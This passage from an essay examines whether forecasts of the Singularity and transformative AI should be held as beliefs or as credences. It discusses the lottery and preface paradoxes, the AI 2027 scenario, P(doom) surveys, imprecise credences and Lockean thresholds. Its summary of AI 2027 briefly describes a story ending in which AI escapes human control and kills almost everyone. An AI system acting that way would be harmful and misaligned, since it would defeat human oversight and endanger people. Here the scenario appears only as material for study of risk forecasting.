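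Holton argues that if people had credences and updated them by Bayes' rule, they should find the version with percentages easier, because those are the numbers the rule uses. People find the counts easier because they treat the problem as arithmetic about women and scans, which means they are reasoning about probabilities rather than with degrees of belief.

Holton thinks that when people know they don't know something, they take more than one possibility seriously without assigning probabilities. For example, someone who hears rumours about a friend may stop telling him secrets but still hope he is honest, without needing a view on how likely that is.

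Most philosophers think it goes too far to deny that credences exist, since people are clearly more confident of some things than of others. Probabilists can also accept all of Holton's evidence, because they are describing how people *should* treat uncertainty. On their view, physicians who get the scan wrong should learn to do the calculation. Nielsen multiplied his three probabilities on paper, and his method works whether or not anyone has such numbers in their head. Holton allows that theorists can use the Bayesian model to work out the best thing to do, but he warns that people with limited minds do not come close to it by imitating the model.

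This warning matters most for changing one's mind. Holton compares beliefs to intentions. Someone who has chosen a restaurant after reading the reviews should not reopen the question because of one more review, but should if they hear of a fire in the kitchen. Holton thinks people should likewise ignore small pieces of new evidence once they have formed a belief, or they would never get on with anything else. Soares criticised this habit because small pieces of evidence can add up. Holton's policy is sensible for choosing a restaurant, but it could leave a forecaster badly out of date in a field where important evidence arrives every month. The AI Futures Project's periodic updates are a reasonable compromise, since the forecasters can leave the question alone between updates and then consider all the evidence that has arrived since the last one.

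### Credences as beliefs about probability

If Holton is right that probabilities are part of what people believe, then a forecaster who gives the Singularity a 20% chance by 2035 believes that its probability by then is 20%. Moon and Jackson defend this form of the belief-first view, although Jackson herself is a dualist. On this view, having a credence of 0.6 in rain means believing that rain is 60% likely, and having a low credence means believing that rain is unlikely. This would support Rudner's complaint that a scientist who announces a probability has still accepted a hypothesis.

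David Christensen objected that no kind of probability fits the view that a credence is a belief about probability. If "probability" means the person's own credence, then a credence is a belief about a credence, which is implausible. If it means a frequency, then someone who is 40% confident that Jocko cheated in Friday's test must be thinking about how often people cheat in similar cases, and usually nobody is. Moon and Jackson answer that people ordinarily use "likely" to mean how well the evidence supports something. Before doing the multiplication, a person can truly say that 567 × 123 is unlikely to be 69,741. The equation is correct 100% of the time, so "unlikely" here cannot be about a frequency.

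Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, give a clearer case. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next coin will have two heads or two tails. After that toss, the next result is fixed, so the objective probability of heads is 0 or 1. But for a person who knows the set-up and has not seen the first toss, the evidence supports heads to degree one-half. Forecasts of the Singularity need to use probability in this second sense, as the degree to which the evidence supports a claim, because nobody has a record of many civilisations from which to count how often a Singularity happened.

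The difficulty is that people have different evidence. Suppose an employee of an AI company has seen unpublished results and gives human-level AI by 2030 a 60% chance, while an outsider gives it 20%. If each is only reporting what their own evidence supports, both may be right and they do not disagree, although they seem to. Buchanan and Dogramaci solve this by saying that people should judge every claim about probability, whoever makes it, by the evidence they themselves have now. The employee should then call the outsider's 20% false, even if it was reasonable. By the same rule, a forecaster who goes from 20% to 40% after learning something new should also say that the earlier 20% was reasonable at the time but wrong.

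Jackson later argued against the belief-first view in *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs* (2021). In her example, a mother hears from her daughter that Billy said that Erica said that she knows he thinks she is angry with him. The mother just manages to follow this and is moderately confident that it is true. On the belief-first view, she must believe that it is *moderately likely* that Billy said that Erica said, and so on. This thought is more complicated than the original, which she could barely grasp, so she can have the credence without being able to have the belief.

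Jackson responds to the objection that there is no sharp line between what a person can and cannot grasp. She says she needs only one possible case with such a line, and that denying there could ever be one is a large commitment. Small children and animals may be a simpler counterexample, since they seem to be more or less confident of things without having any idea of probability. Neither argument applies to published forecasts, because someone who writes "20% by 2035" understands what it means and presents it as correct.

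A probabilist could therefore accept the belief-first view without changing anything in practice. A listener who wants to know whether the Singularity is coming will still get the answer 20%, and calling that number a belief will not make the answer more satisfying.

### The lottery and the preface

If people do have both beliefs and credences, how high must a credence be before belief is reasonable? The lottery paradox suggests that no credence short of certainty is high enough. Suppose a credence of 0.95 is enough for belief, and a lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win.

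1. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so one should believe that it will lose. The same goes for each of the other tickets.
2. If one should believe each of two things, one should believe both together. Philosophers call this closure.
3. Applying closure again and again, one should believe that all 100 tickets will lose.
4. But one knows that a ticket will win.

The problem comes from combining the beliefs. The probability that tickets 1 and 2 both lose is 98%. The probability that the first six all lose is 94%, which is already below the threshold. It falls to 49% for the first 51 tickets and to zero for all 100. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because even if belief requires a probability of 99.9%, a lottery with 10,000 tickets causes the same problem.

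The preface paradox is about a careful author who believes every statement in her book, but writes in the preface that it must contain a mistake. If the book makes 300 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 5%. By closure she should believe that the book has no mistakes, but she would be foolish to. A forecaster can make much the same mistake by believing each of Nielsen's three steps because it is 80% likely, and then concluding that the Singularity will happen, when the probability of that conclusion is 51%.

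Some philosophers respond by giving up closure. Others reserve belief for complete certainty, but then hardly anybody believes it will be sunny tomorrow. A third response is that a high probability does not by itself make belief reasonable. Jackson's overview supports this with a case from Lara Buchak. Someone leaves their phone in a seminar room with only Jake and Barbara there, and returns to find it gone. If men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones, the probability that Jake took it is 10 in 11, or 91%. Yet it seems wrong to believe that he did, and a court would not convict him, because none of the evidence is about Jake in particular. Similarly, the evidence about lottery tickets gives the proportion that lose but does not distinguish one ticket from another.

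Soares's urn, with 99 red balls and one white one, is equivalent to a lottery with 100 tickets. Philosophers who accept this third response would agree with Soares that the student should not believe that a red ball will come out. But they would not count the student's mistake against beliefs in general, because the student had only a proportion as evidence. The teacher's own trust in the woman's account of the machine was an ordinary belief of the kind Staffel describes.

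The probabilist's strong reply is that the paradoxes arise only for beliefs. A person can, without contradiction, give each ticket a 99% chance of losing and a 0% chance that all of them lose. An author can likewise be 99% sure of each statement in a book and 5% sure that all of them are true.

The case of the phone needs a different reply, and Staffel offers one, although she thinks people do have beliefs. If blaming Jake requires evidence about Jake, we can require a high credence based on such evidence, without also requiring belief. Civil courts work roughly this way. They ask whether a claim is more than 50% likely, which is often too little for belief, but they still do not accept purely statistical evidence.

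### Models that are partly right

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to an assumption that both sides share, that a hypothesis is simply true or false. "The Earth is a sphere" is not exactly true, since the Earth has mountains, but it is much closer to the truth than "the Earth is flat". Newton's mechanics is also false, but much better than Aristotle's. A credence measures how likely a theory is to be true, not how close it is to the truth, so someone who knows that both theories are strictly false should give both a credence of almost zero, which doesn't reflect how much better Newton's is.

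Ngo thinks that inquiry consists mainly of building models, meaning simplified structures that match the world in some respects. Bayesian reasoning starts once the models exist. It works well when people have already thought of all the hypotheses and only need to find out which one is exactly right. Physicists trying to unify quantum theory with gravity are not in that position, because they lack the right theory to test. Ngo says they would have finished long ago if each doctorate in the field had contributed one bit of usable evidence, enough to rule out half the remaining possibilities. He also thinks that nobody should be very confident about superintelligence, because nobody yet has a sophisticated model of it.

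The Singularity hypothesis could easily turn out to be partly right. Machines might take over AI research, improve themselves quickly for two years and then level off, after transforming some industries and barely changing others. A forecaster who had given the Singularity a 20% probability would then have trouble saying whether it had happened.

One reader of Ngo's essay replied that the error in an approximation is an amount, not a degree of truth. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, they might be off by some number of metres, but "between 450 and 550 metres" is true or false, and can have a probability. Alexander's forecasts already work like this, because he defines AGI by the share of knowledge-work jobs that it could do. The reader conceded that Bayesian theory offers little help in finding a good model, so Ngo's point stands for questions where people do not yet know what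 to measure. But it does not favour belief over credence, because someone who believes outright that the Earth is a sphere also has to account for the mountains.

### A scenario with a year in its name

People who publish forecasts also have to decide what to tell others. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems speed up AI research during 2026 and come close to automating programming by early 2027. China steals the leading American company's model. By the end of 2027, AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030, while in the other the company slows down and humans stay in control.

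The year in the title of *AI 2027* was earlier than its authors' medians. Alexander, a co-author, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode, the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The others had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about 80% of the outcomes they expected.

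The mode of a forecast, its single most likely year, can still be unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives 12% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 18% to 2028, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. The median is the end of 2028 and the mode is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that 2027 is wrong. Football pundits who say "I think Tranmere will win" about a league with dozens of teams are naming the most likely winner, and may think that Tranmere probably won't win. Weatherson uses "belief" for something stronger, which a person would use as a starting point when deciding what to do. Readers could take the title of *AI 2027* as naming the most likely year or as stating a belief in this stronger sense.

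Lifland explained the choice in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people something to disagree with and build on, and makes the subject feel more real. The authors had to include details they considered unlikely, such as particular goals for the AI systems in the story, which he recalled thinking had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

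He also pointed out that a writer cannot just pick the most likely event at every step. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary. In any given month, most likely nothing extraordinary happens, so a story that followed the most likely course each month would never include such an event. But over three years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. A story can therefore be unlikely even if every step in it is likely, for the same reason that the author in the preface paradox should expect a mistake.

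A distribution over dates leaves out what causes what and in which order, which a story has to settle. Writing the story also showed its authors a problem that a list of percentages for each year would not have. They tried for some time to write a good ending in which people needed much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but could not find one whose international politics they believed.

The probabilist's reply is to publish the story together with its probability. The authors did much of this by putting numerical forecasts beside the text, and they added the second ending partly so that readers would not think they were sure of the first. In their launch post, Kokotajlo and Lifland called themselves highly uncertain and hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality". But the title was more memorable than any of these qualifications. In the interview, Lifland said that more people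 fixed on the exact year than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to find it was not the authors' median. When Kokotajlo's median for AGI later moved from 2028 to 2030, some newspapers measured the change from the 2027 in the title, which made a two-year shift look like a three-year one.

If 2027 passed without superhuman AI, a reader who thinks in probabilities would change their views only slightly. Suppose the reader gives equal credence to a fast view, which puts the chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 at 20%, and a slow view, which puts it at 2%. If it does not arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.82, and the reader's credence in the fast view drops from 50% to 45%. But a reader who took the title as a flat prediction would think the authors had been refuted, and might stop listening to their warnings as well. One critic feared that the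 public would come to see AI safety the way it sees the predictions of an apocalypse in 2012. One of the authors called this a reasonable concern and said they should probably have made their uncertainty clearer at the start.

The penalty grows if forecasters become more confident, as Lifland and his colleagues had by November 2026. If the probability under the fast view in the example were 65% instead of 20%, the same failure would lower the reader's credence in that view from 50% to about 26%.

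A forecaster can summarize a forecast without naming a single year or listing many percentages. The philosopher Toby Ord, who argues for broad distributions, has suggested telling people that leading forecasters cannot rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Someone with no training in statistics can understand that statement, and it would not become false if transformative AI had not arrived by the end of 2027.

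## The view that some questions deserve neither a belief nor a number

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely it is that, before 2050, advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, other respondents thought it was low, and some said people know far too little to make an estimate.

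Declining to estimate means suspending judgement, which is different from having a credence of 50%. Someone with a credence of 50% in human-level AI by 2035 should accept a bet that pays $3 if it arrives and costs $2 if it does not, and should also accept the same bet with the outcomes reversed. Someone who suspends judgement is not committed to accepting either bet. A person can also suspend judgement about each of Nielsen's three steps and about the Singularity as a whole. If that meant giving each step a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the Singularity would have a probability of 12.5%, and the person would have to call it unlikely instead of suspending judgement about it.

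Some people refuse to give a number because they think nobody has a reliable method for producing one. Critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper, refuse because they think the future depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. Other philosophers accept probabilities but think that weak evidence supports a range of them rather than a single number.

### Estimates without a method

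The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not rely on estimates of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In their view, a forecaster could justify an estimate by past frequencies, a theory or a record of good forecasts, and all three fail for this risk. They made the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published on AI as Normal Technology. When they reissued the essay there in 2026, they added a preface calling the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

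Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

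A good theory can help forecasters estimate the probability of an event when they lack data on how often it happens. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, some forecasters assume that a human-level machine will need about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption is much shakier than the physics of impacts, and it doesn't help them estimate whether people would stay in control of the machine.

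That leaves the forecaster's record as a reason to trust a forecast. Forecasters have shown measurable skill at predicting elections and other political events. But if one of them announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of existential risk.

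They also argue that a forecaster's record is very weak evidence of how well that person handles small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first has the better log loss, and about a trillion to show it with the Brier score. It would take so many because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point.

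This overstates the difficulty, because one could look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about 10 out of 2,000 such events would happen, rather than the 20 that a 1% forecast implies. If the 1% forecasts were accurate, chance would produce a shortfall that large only about once in a hundred times. Checking whether someone can tell one in a million from one in a hundred thousand would take an impractical number of events. But many of the disputed estimates for AI lie between 1% and 20%, and researchers can check a forecaster's calibration in that range on other subjects. It is harder to establish whether the result would carry over to AI.

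Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules lead uncertain forecasters to give higher estimates. For example, a forecaster who finds 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible expects to score best by reporting the mean, 2.8%, although three of the four figures are lower. The worry about who becomes a forecaster is reasonable, but the one about scoring rules is not. The expected loss from a disaster also depends on the mean, so the forecaster should use 2.8% when making decisions.

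The political part of their case is stronger. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike a gambler setting odds on a horse race. If officials stop companies from releasing AI models openly because forecasters put the risk of extinction at 10%, the companies can reasonably ask where the 10% came from.

A government that does nothing is also acting on a view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers rightly objected that they cannot be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader also wanted policies that would help if the risk is high, and a policy chosen to be harmless if the risk is negligible might not help in that case.

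Narayanan and Kapoor think it useful to forecast AI's economic effects and its performance on particular tasks, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts who make forecasts about AI. They warn, though, that making a question easy to score can make it unimportant. When they wrote, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, because success in graduate exams counted as matching human intelligence. They did not think governments would learn much from such a result.

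The economist Tim Harford criticised "P(doom)", the popular name for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, in a Financial Times column in September 2026. Good forecasters define an event, set a deadline and wait, but Harford points out that this hardly works if the event is everyone's death. The AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf makes the related objection, in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. A forecast of extinction can be scored only if people survive, and then a forecaster who said 0.1% will score better than one who said 10%, regardless of which forecast was more reasonable.

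Harford also complains that even an accurate number may be of little use. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers forecast world demand for computing power without asking what form the computers would take. A perfect forecast would not have warned them about laptops and games consoles. Harford wonders whether people who exchange P(doom) estimates are avoiding a serious conversation about how to regulate AI. This is a good reason not to stop at a number, but people can give a number and a story together, as *AI 2027* does. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, defends that combination against Narayanan and Kapoor and adds that numbers let others track who predicts AI progress well.

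### How widely experts disagree

If experts had good grounds for their estimates, one might expect the estimates to be closer together. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and asked them to assume that machines would eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, while 38% of researchers gave it at least 10%. 64% gave some probability to both an extremely bad outcome and an extremely good one.

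The next round took place in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Only about 10% of the researchers invited had replied. Hanania gives the quartiles, the figures that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. They show a wide spread, as do those from a tournament in 2022 in which superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, debated AI experts for months:

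| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 1% | 10% | 25% |

The tournament figures in the table cover only extinction by 2100, so the last row is not directly comparable with the others. But the superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament answered the same question, had a financial incentive to persuade each other, and mostly did not change their minds.

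Small changes in a question can also change the answers greatly. In the 2024 survey, the median year by which machines had an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2042. The median for the automation of every *occupation* was 2098, although an occupation consists largely of tasks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports an even bigger difference. When researchers asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People who give such different answers probably had no definite credence before somebody asked.

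Scott Alexander offers another defence of numbers. He says that an expert's probability points to the expert's arguments, much as "climatologists believe global warming is real" points to the work of climatologists. This is a fair description, but climatologists mostly agree and AI experts do not, so an outsider who tries to defer to AI experts has to choose among them or average their answers. Some of the experts may also be better informed than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety.

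Although the researchers disagree widely, the surveys support giving a wide range of probabilities better than they support having no opinion. Someone who knew only that half of the researchers answered between 1% and 25% would have trouble defending an estimate of one in a billion or 99%.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Narayanan and Kapoor think that better methods could make AI forecasts reliable one day, although they do not expect it. Critical rationalists have an objection that better methods would not remove. Popper set it out in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

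1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods what people will discover later, because anyone who could would already have made the discovery.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper still allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, such as the predictions of economic theories. The physicist David Deutsch extended the argument to probabilities in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In Russian roulette, a player knows the possible outcomes and can work out the chance of each. But the future of civilisation depends on ideas nobody has had yet, so people do not know all the possible outcomes, let alone how likely they are. In 1900 people had not thought of nuclear power or the internet, so they did not even consider them improbable.

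A Bayesian can accept that nobody knows the content of a future discovery and still give a probability that someone will make it. For example, a mathematician can bet that somebody will prove a conjecture within ten years without knowing the proof, based on how hard the problem looks, how many people are working on it and how fast they are progressing. A forecaster has the same kinds of evidence about human-level AI.

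Deutsch's point about unknown outcomes is harder to answer. A forecaster can set aside some probability for possibilities that nobody has thought of, but cannot easily say how much, or which evidence would count for or against them. The objection is therefore stronger against forecasts of what the world would be like after superhuman AI, which Vinge also expected to fail, than against forecasts of whether such AI will arrive.

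The computer scientist Vaden Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, makes a different argument, against the idea that people decide by calculating expected values. To do the calculation, a person must first choose a list of options and a probability and value for each outcome. That choice is itself a decision. If that decision also required an expected-value calculation, the person would need another set of options, probabilities and values, and so on without end.

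Masrani's correspondent replied that people are born with some values, some credences and some ways of updating them, so the regress has a starting point. Masrani accepts that this would stop the regress, but points out that the explanation then relies on evolution as well as decision theory. The regress argument also proves little, because every method of deciding has to start somewhere, and Masrani admits that the critical rationalist's method has its own regress.

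With that method, a person thinks of possible actions, invites as much criticism of each as the decision deserves, thinks of better ones, and chooses the one that best survives the criticism. When a friend asked Masrani whether to quit a job, he asked whether the friend could work part-time, take leave or change something about the job, rather than comparing the expected values of staying and leaving. Looking for other options is good advice because a calculation can only compare the options somebody has put into it.

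Alexander argues that people cannot avoid probabilities even when they have no model. He imagines a president who learns that a flying saucer is approaching. The president would put the military on alert, but not the banana plantations, because the aliens seem more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replies that the president merely thinks of several actions and rejects those that would achieve nothing. But judging that an action would achieve nothing already means judging that it is very unlikely to succeed. Criticism without any sense of how likely things are also leads to the wrong decision in Jeffrey's vaccine example. "This batch might contain live virus" is an equally sound criticism of the doctor's plan and the vet's plan, but only the doctor should give up the plan, because of the size of the risk compared with the stakes.

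Masrani is more persuasive when he objects to experts using numbers in place of arguments. Toby Ord started from a rough view among experts that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines another expert who replies that the chance is 0.00001%. If neither gives a reason, listeners learn nothing. Masrani would accept a probability constrained by real or simulated data, and he still thinks working on the risks of AI is the decision that best survives criticism.

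### A set of probabilities

A person has an *imprecise credence* when a set of probability distributions describes their opinion better than any single distribution. Someone might think that the evidence rules out a probability of 0.1% or 90% for the Singularity by 2040 but gives no reason to prefer 12% to 13%. Their credence could then run from 1% to 50%. They have no weights for the probabilities in that range, so they can't average them into a single number, as a forecaster can by weighting METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed.

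Suppose a government with this opinion can spend 10 units on preparations that would prevent a loss of 100 units if the Singularity came by 2040. Its expected loss depends on which probability in the range one uses:

| Probability of the Singularity by 2040 | Expected loss if it prepares | Expected loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 |

Preparing is better than not preparing only if the probability is above 10%. Because the range of probabilities extends both above and below 10%, neither choice is better than the other, but they are not equally good either. If they were, lowering the cost of preparing from 10 to 9 would make preparing better, but the government still could not rank them, because not preparing would remain better at any probability below 9%. Philosophers call such options incomparable.

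The range does settle some choices. Preparations that cost half a unit are worth buying even at 1%, and those that cost 60 are not worth buying even at 50%. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that suit a range of estimates more exact. For preparations between those extremes, the government needs another rule. If it wants the smallest expected loss in the worst case, it will prepare, because preparing costs 10 and not preparing has an expected loss of up to 50. But this rule depends only on the top of the range, so the government would do the same if its credence were exactly 50%.

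Imprecise credences also have an odd feature called *dilation*, in which learning something makes an opinion less definite. Suppose an outsider's credence that an AI company has secretly built a machine able to replace its own researchers runs from 1% to 50%. An employee who knows the truth tosses a fair coin and hides the result, so the outsider's credence in heads is exactly 50%. She then says truthfully, "Either it's heads and we have the machine, or it's tails and we don't." The outsider now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the company has the machine. Her statement gives the outsider no evidence about the machine, so that credence stays at 1% to 50%, and the credence in heads has to widen to the same range.

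If the coin and the machine had not matched, the employee would have said, "Either it's heads and we don't have the machine, or it's tails and we do." The outsider's credence in heads would then have ranged from 50% to 99%. The outsider could tell in advance that either statement would replace an exact opinion about the coin with a vague one. That seems a strange effect for information to have. If the outsider had a precise credence of 20% in the machine, their credence in heads would move to either 20% or 80%, which average to the original 50%. Defenders of imprecise credence reply that dilation is correct, because the outsider has learned that the coin is tied to something the outsider knows very little about.

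The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), argued that imprecise credences give bad advice when people make several decisions in a row. With stakes adapted to a range of 1% to 50%, his argument uses two bets:

| | Singularity by 2040 | No Singularity by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $30 | win $10 |
| Bet B | win $35 | lose $5 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

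A bookmaker offers a person bet A and then bet B, and the person knows in advance that both are coming. Bet A has a positive expected value if the probability is below 25%, and bet B does if it is above 12.5%, so anyone with a single probability will take at least one. A person whose credence runs from 1% to 50% may refuse A because it loses money on average at the top of the range, and then refuse B because it loses money on average at the bottom. By refusing both, that person gives up the $5 that taking both would have guaranteed.

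One reply is that people should judge the two decisions together. Every distribution in the set favours taking both bets over taking neither, so a person who has refused A should take B. Elga objects that someone who was never offered A may still refuse B, although both people now have the same opinions and face the same bet. Defenders can accept this difference and say that people must sometimes take account of what they have already refused. That requirement seems manageable for a government that plans its AI policies together. It is a more serious problem for one that decides on each policy separately, since it could reject every precaution and every investment in turn and end up with a combination that no probability in its range supports.

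### One number, and how easily it would move

Alexander defends single probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that percentages are a more exact way to say what people already express with words like "unlikely". Everyone agrees that an expert may call a Mars landing before 2050 "unlikely", but the same word applies to reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, which are unlikely to very different degrees. Space agencies would also plan differently for a 5% chance and a 25% chance.

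Alexander uses three cases to answer the objection that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has: a fair coin, a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way, and an unknown process with two groups of outcomes arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 50% in each case, although the person knows much more about the fair coin. A probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask.

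Alexander also argues that if Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives a president's impeachment a 17% chance, an oil trader who relies on that figure will do better in the long run than one who picks another. He admits that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than this, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to state a lightly held opinion. He even says that someone with no knowledge at all should give 50% to AI destroying the world. This is doubtful, because a person who divided the future into extinction, a lasting loss of human control, and neither could just as well give each a third.

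Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. They disagree with people who want governments to act on lightly held numbers as if a tested method had produced them. A listener cannot tell from "20%" alone whether it is a lightly held estimate or the result of a tested method.

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis thinks that uncertain people should give their exact best guess and say how far they would expect it to move if they learned more. People often round the figure instead, or use a phrase such as "fairly unlikely". For example, a forecaster could give a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan this year, and add that they expect five more hours of work to change the figure by six percentage points.

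Alexander's coins show what Lewis means by resilience. Two people both give heads 50% on the first toss, but only one has a resilient credence. That person knows the coin is fair, and after ten heads in a row still gives heads 50% on the next toss. The other at first thought every degree of bias equally likely, and after the same ten heads should give heads 11/12, or about 92%.

Resilience can also change what people should do. Suppose the government that can spend 10 units to prevent a loss of 100 gives the Singularity by 2040 a probability of 20%. Preparing costs 10 and not preparing has an expected loss of 20, so it should prepare. Now suppose a month's study has a one-third chance of raising the probability to 50% and a two-thirds chance of lowering it to 5%. (These have to average to 20%, because a government that expected its estimate to rise should raise it now.) The government would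 prepare if the probability rose, at a cost of 10, and wouldn't if it fell, with an expected loss of 5. The average is 6.7, so the study is worth up to 3.3 units. If the 20% were so resilient that no study could change it, the study would be worth nothing.

The 50% and the 5% are guesses too, so critics can still ask where they come from. But forecasters can check such guesses without waiting for the Singularity. Lewis suggests that they compare how much they expected further thought to change their estimates with how much it actually did.

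## What accuracy is lost when a distribution becomes a belief

A forecaster with a distribution can still give a yes-or-no answer. Under the Lockean thesis, the forecaster should believe whatever has a high enough credence. The thesis does not set a threshold, but philosophers have derived one from the aim of having accurate beliefs.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a true belief earns R points, a false belief costs W points, and suspending judgement earns nothing. A person with credence p in a proposition can expect pR − (1 − p)W points from believing it. This is more than zero exactly when

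p > W ÷ (R + W)

If R is 1 and W is 2, the threshold is two-thirds. Believing that it will rain then scores an average of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points at a credence of 70%, and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 points at 60%.

Easwaran (2016) first proved this result in *Dr. Truthlove*. Dorst uses it in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* to defend the Lockean thesis. Easwaran wants to explain credences in terms of beliefs, while Dorst wants to do the reverse.

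The values of R and W depend on how a person weighs two aims that William James distinguished, finding truth and avoiding error. Someone who cared only about finding truth could believe everything, and someone who cared only about avoiding error could believe nothing. Dorst argues that W must be larger than R. If R were larger, a person could believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails, and be sure of a net gain. This requirement keeps the threshold above one-half but allows both 51% and 99%.

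The proof scores each belief separately and adds up the points. Dorst does not require people to believe what follows from their other beliefs, because he wants to see which rules the pursuit of accuracy supports by itself.

### Transformative AI in three periods

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a 25% chance of arriving before 2030, 50% in the 2030s, and 25% later or never. If R is 3 and W is 7, the threshold is 0.7.

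| Proposition | Credence | Expected points from believing it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It comes before 2040 | 75% | 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 7 = 0.5 | Believe |
| It does not come before 2030 | 75% | 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 7 = 0.5 | Believe |
| It comes in the 2030s | 50% | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 7 = −2 | Suspend judgement |

The first two propositions together entail the third. The forecaster has ruled out two of the three periods, but should not believe in the one that is left. Each belief has a 25% chance of being false, and they cannot both be false, so the chance that one of them is false is 50%. The lottery paradox arises in the same way, but three periods are enough to cause the problem.

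A forecaster who holds only the two beliefs gains 6 points if transformative AI comes in the 2030s and loses 4 if it doesn't, an average gain of 1. A forecaster who also draws the conclusion gains 9 points or loses 11, an average loss of 1. Drawing the conclusion therefore makes the forecaster's beliefs less accurate on average, even though the inference is valid.

Reasoning from a single belief is safe, because whatever follows from it is at least as probable as the belief itself. Someone who believes "before 2040" can safely believe "before 2050". Only combining beliefs is unsafe. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) shows that a set of threshold beliefs contains everything that follows from it if it contains every conjunction of its members. A forecaster who wants to combine two beliefs therefore has to go back to the distribution. This weakens the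 case that beliefs save effort, since most plans rely on several assumptions. A plan that would work only if transformative AI came neither before 2030 nor after 2039 has an even chance of failing, although the forecaster believes both of its assumptions.

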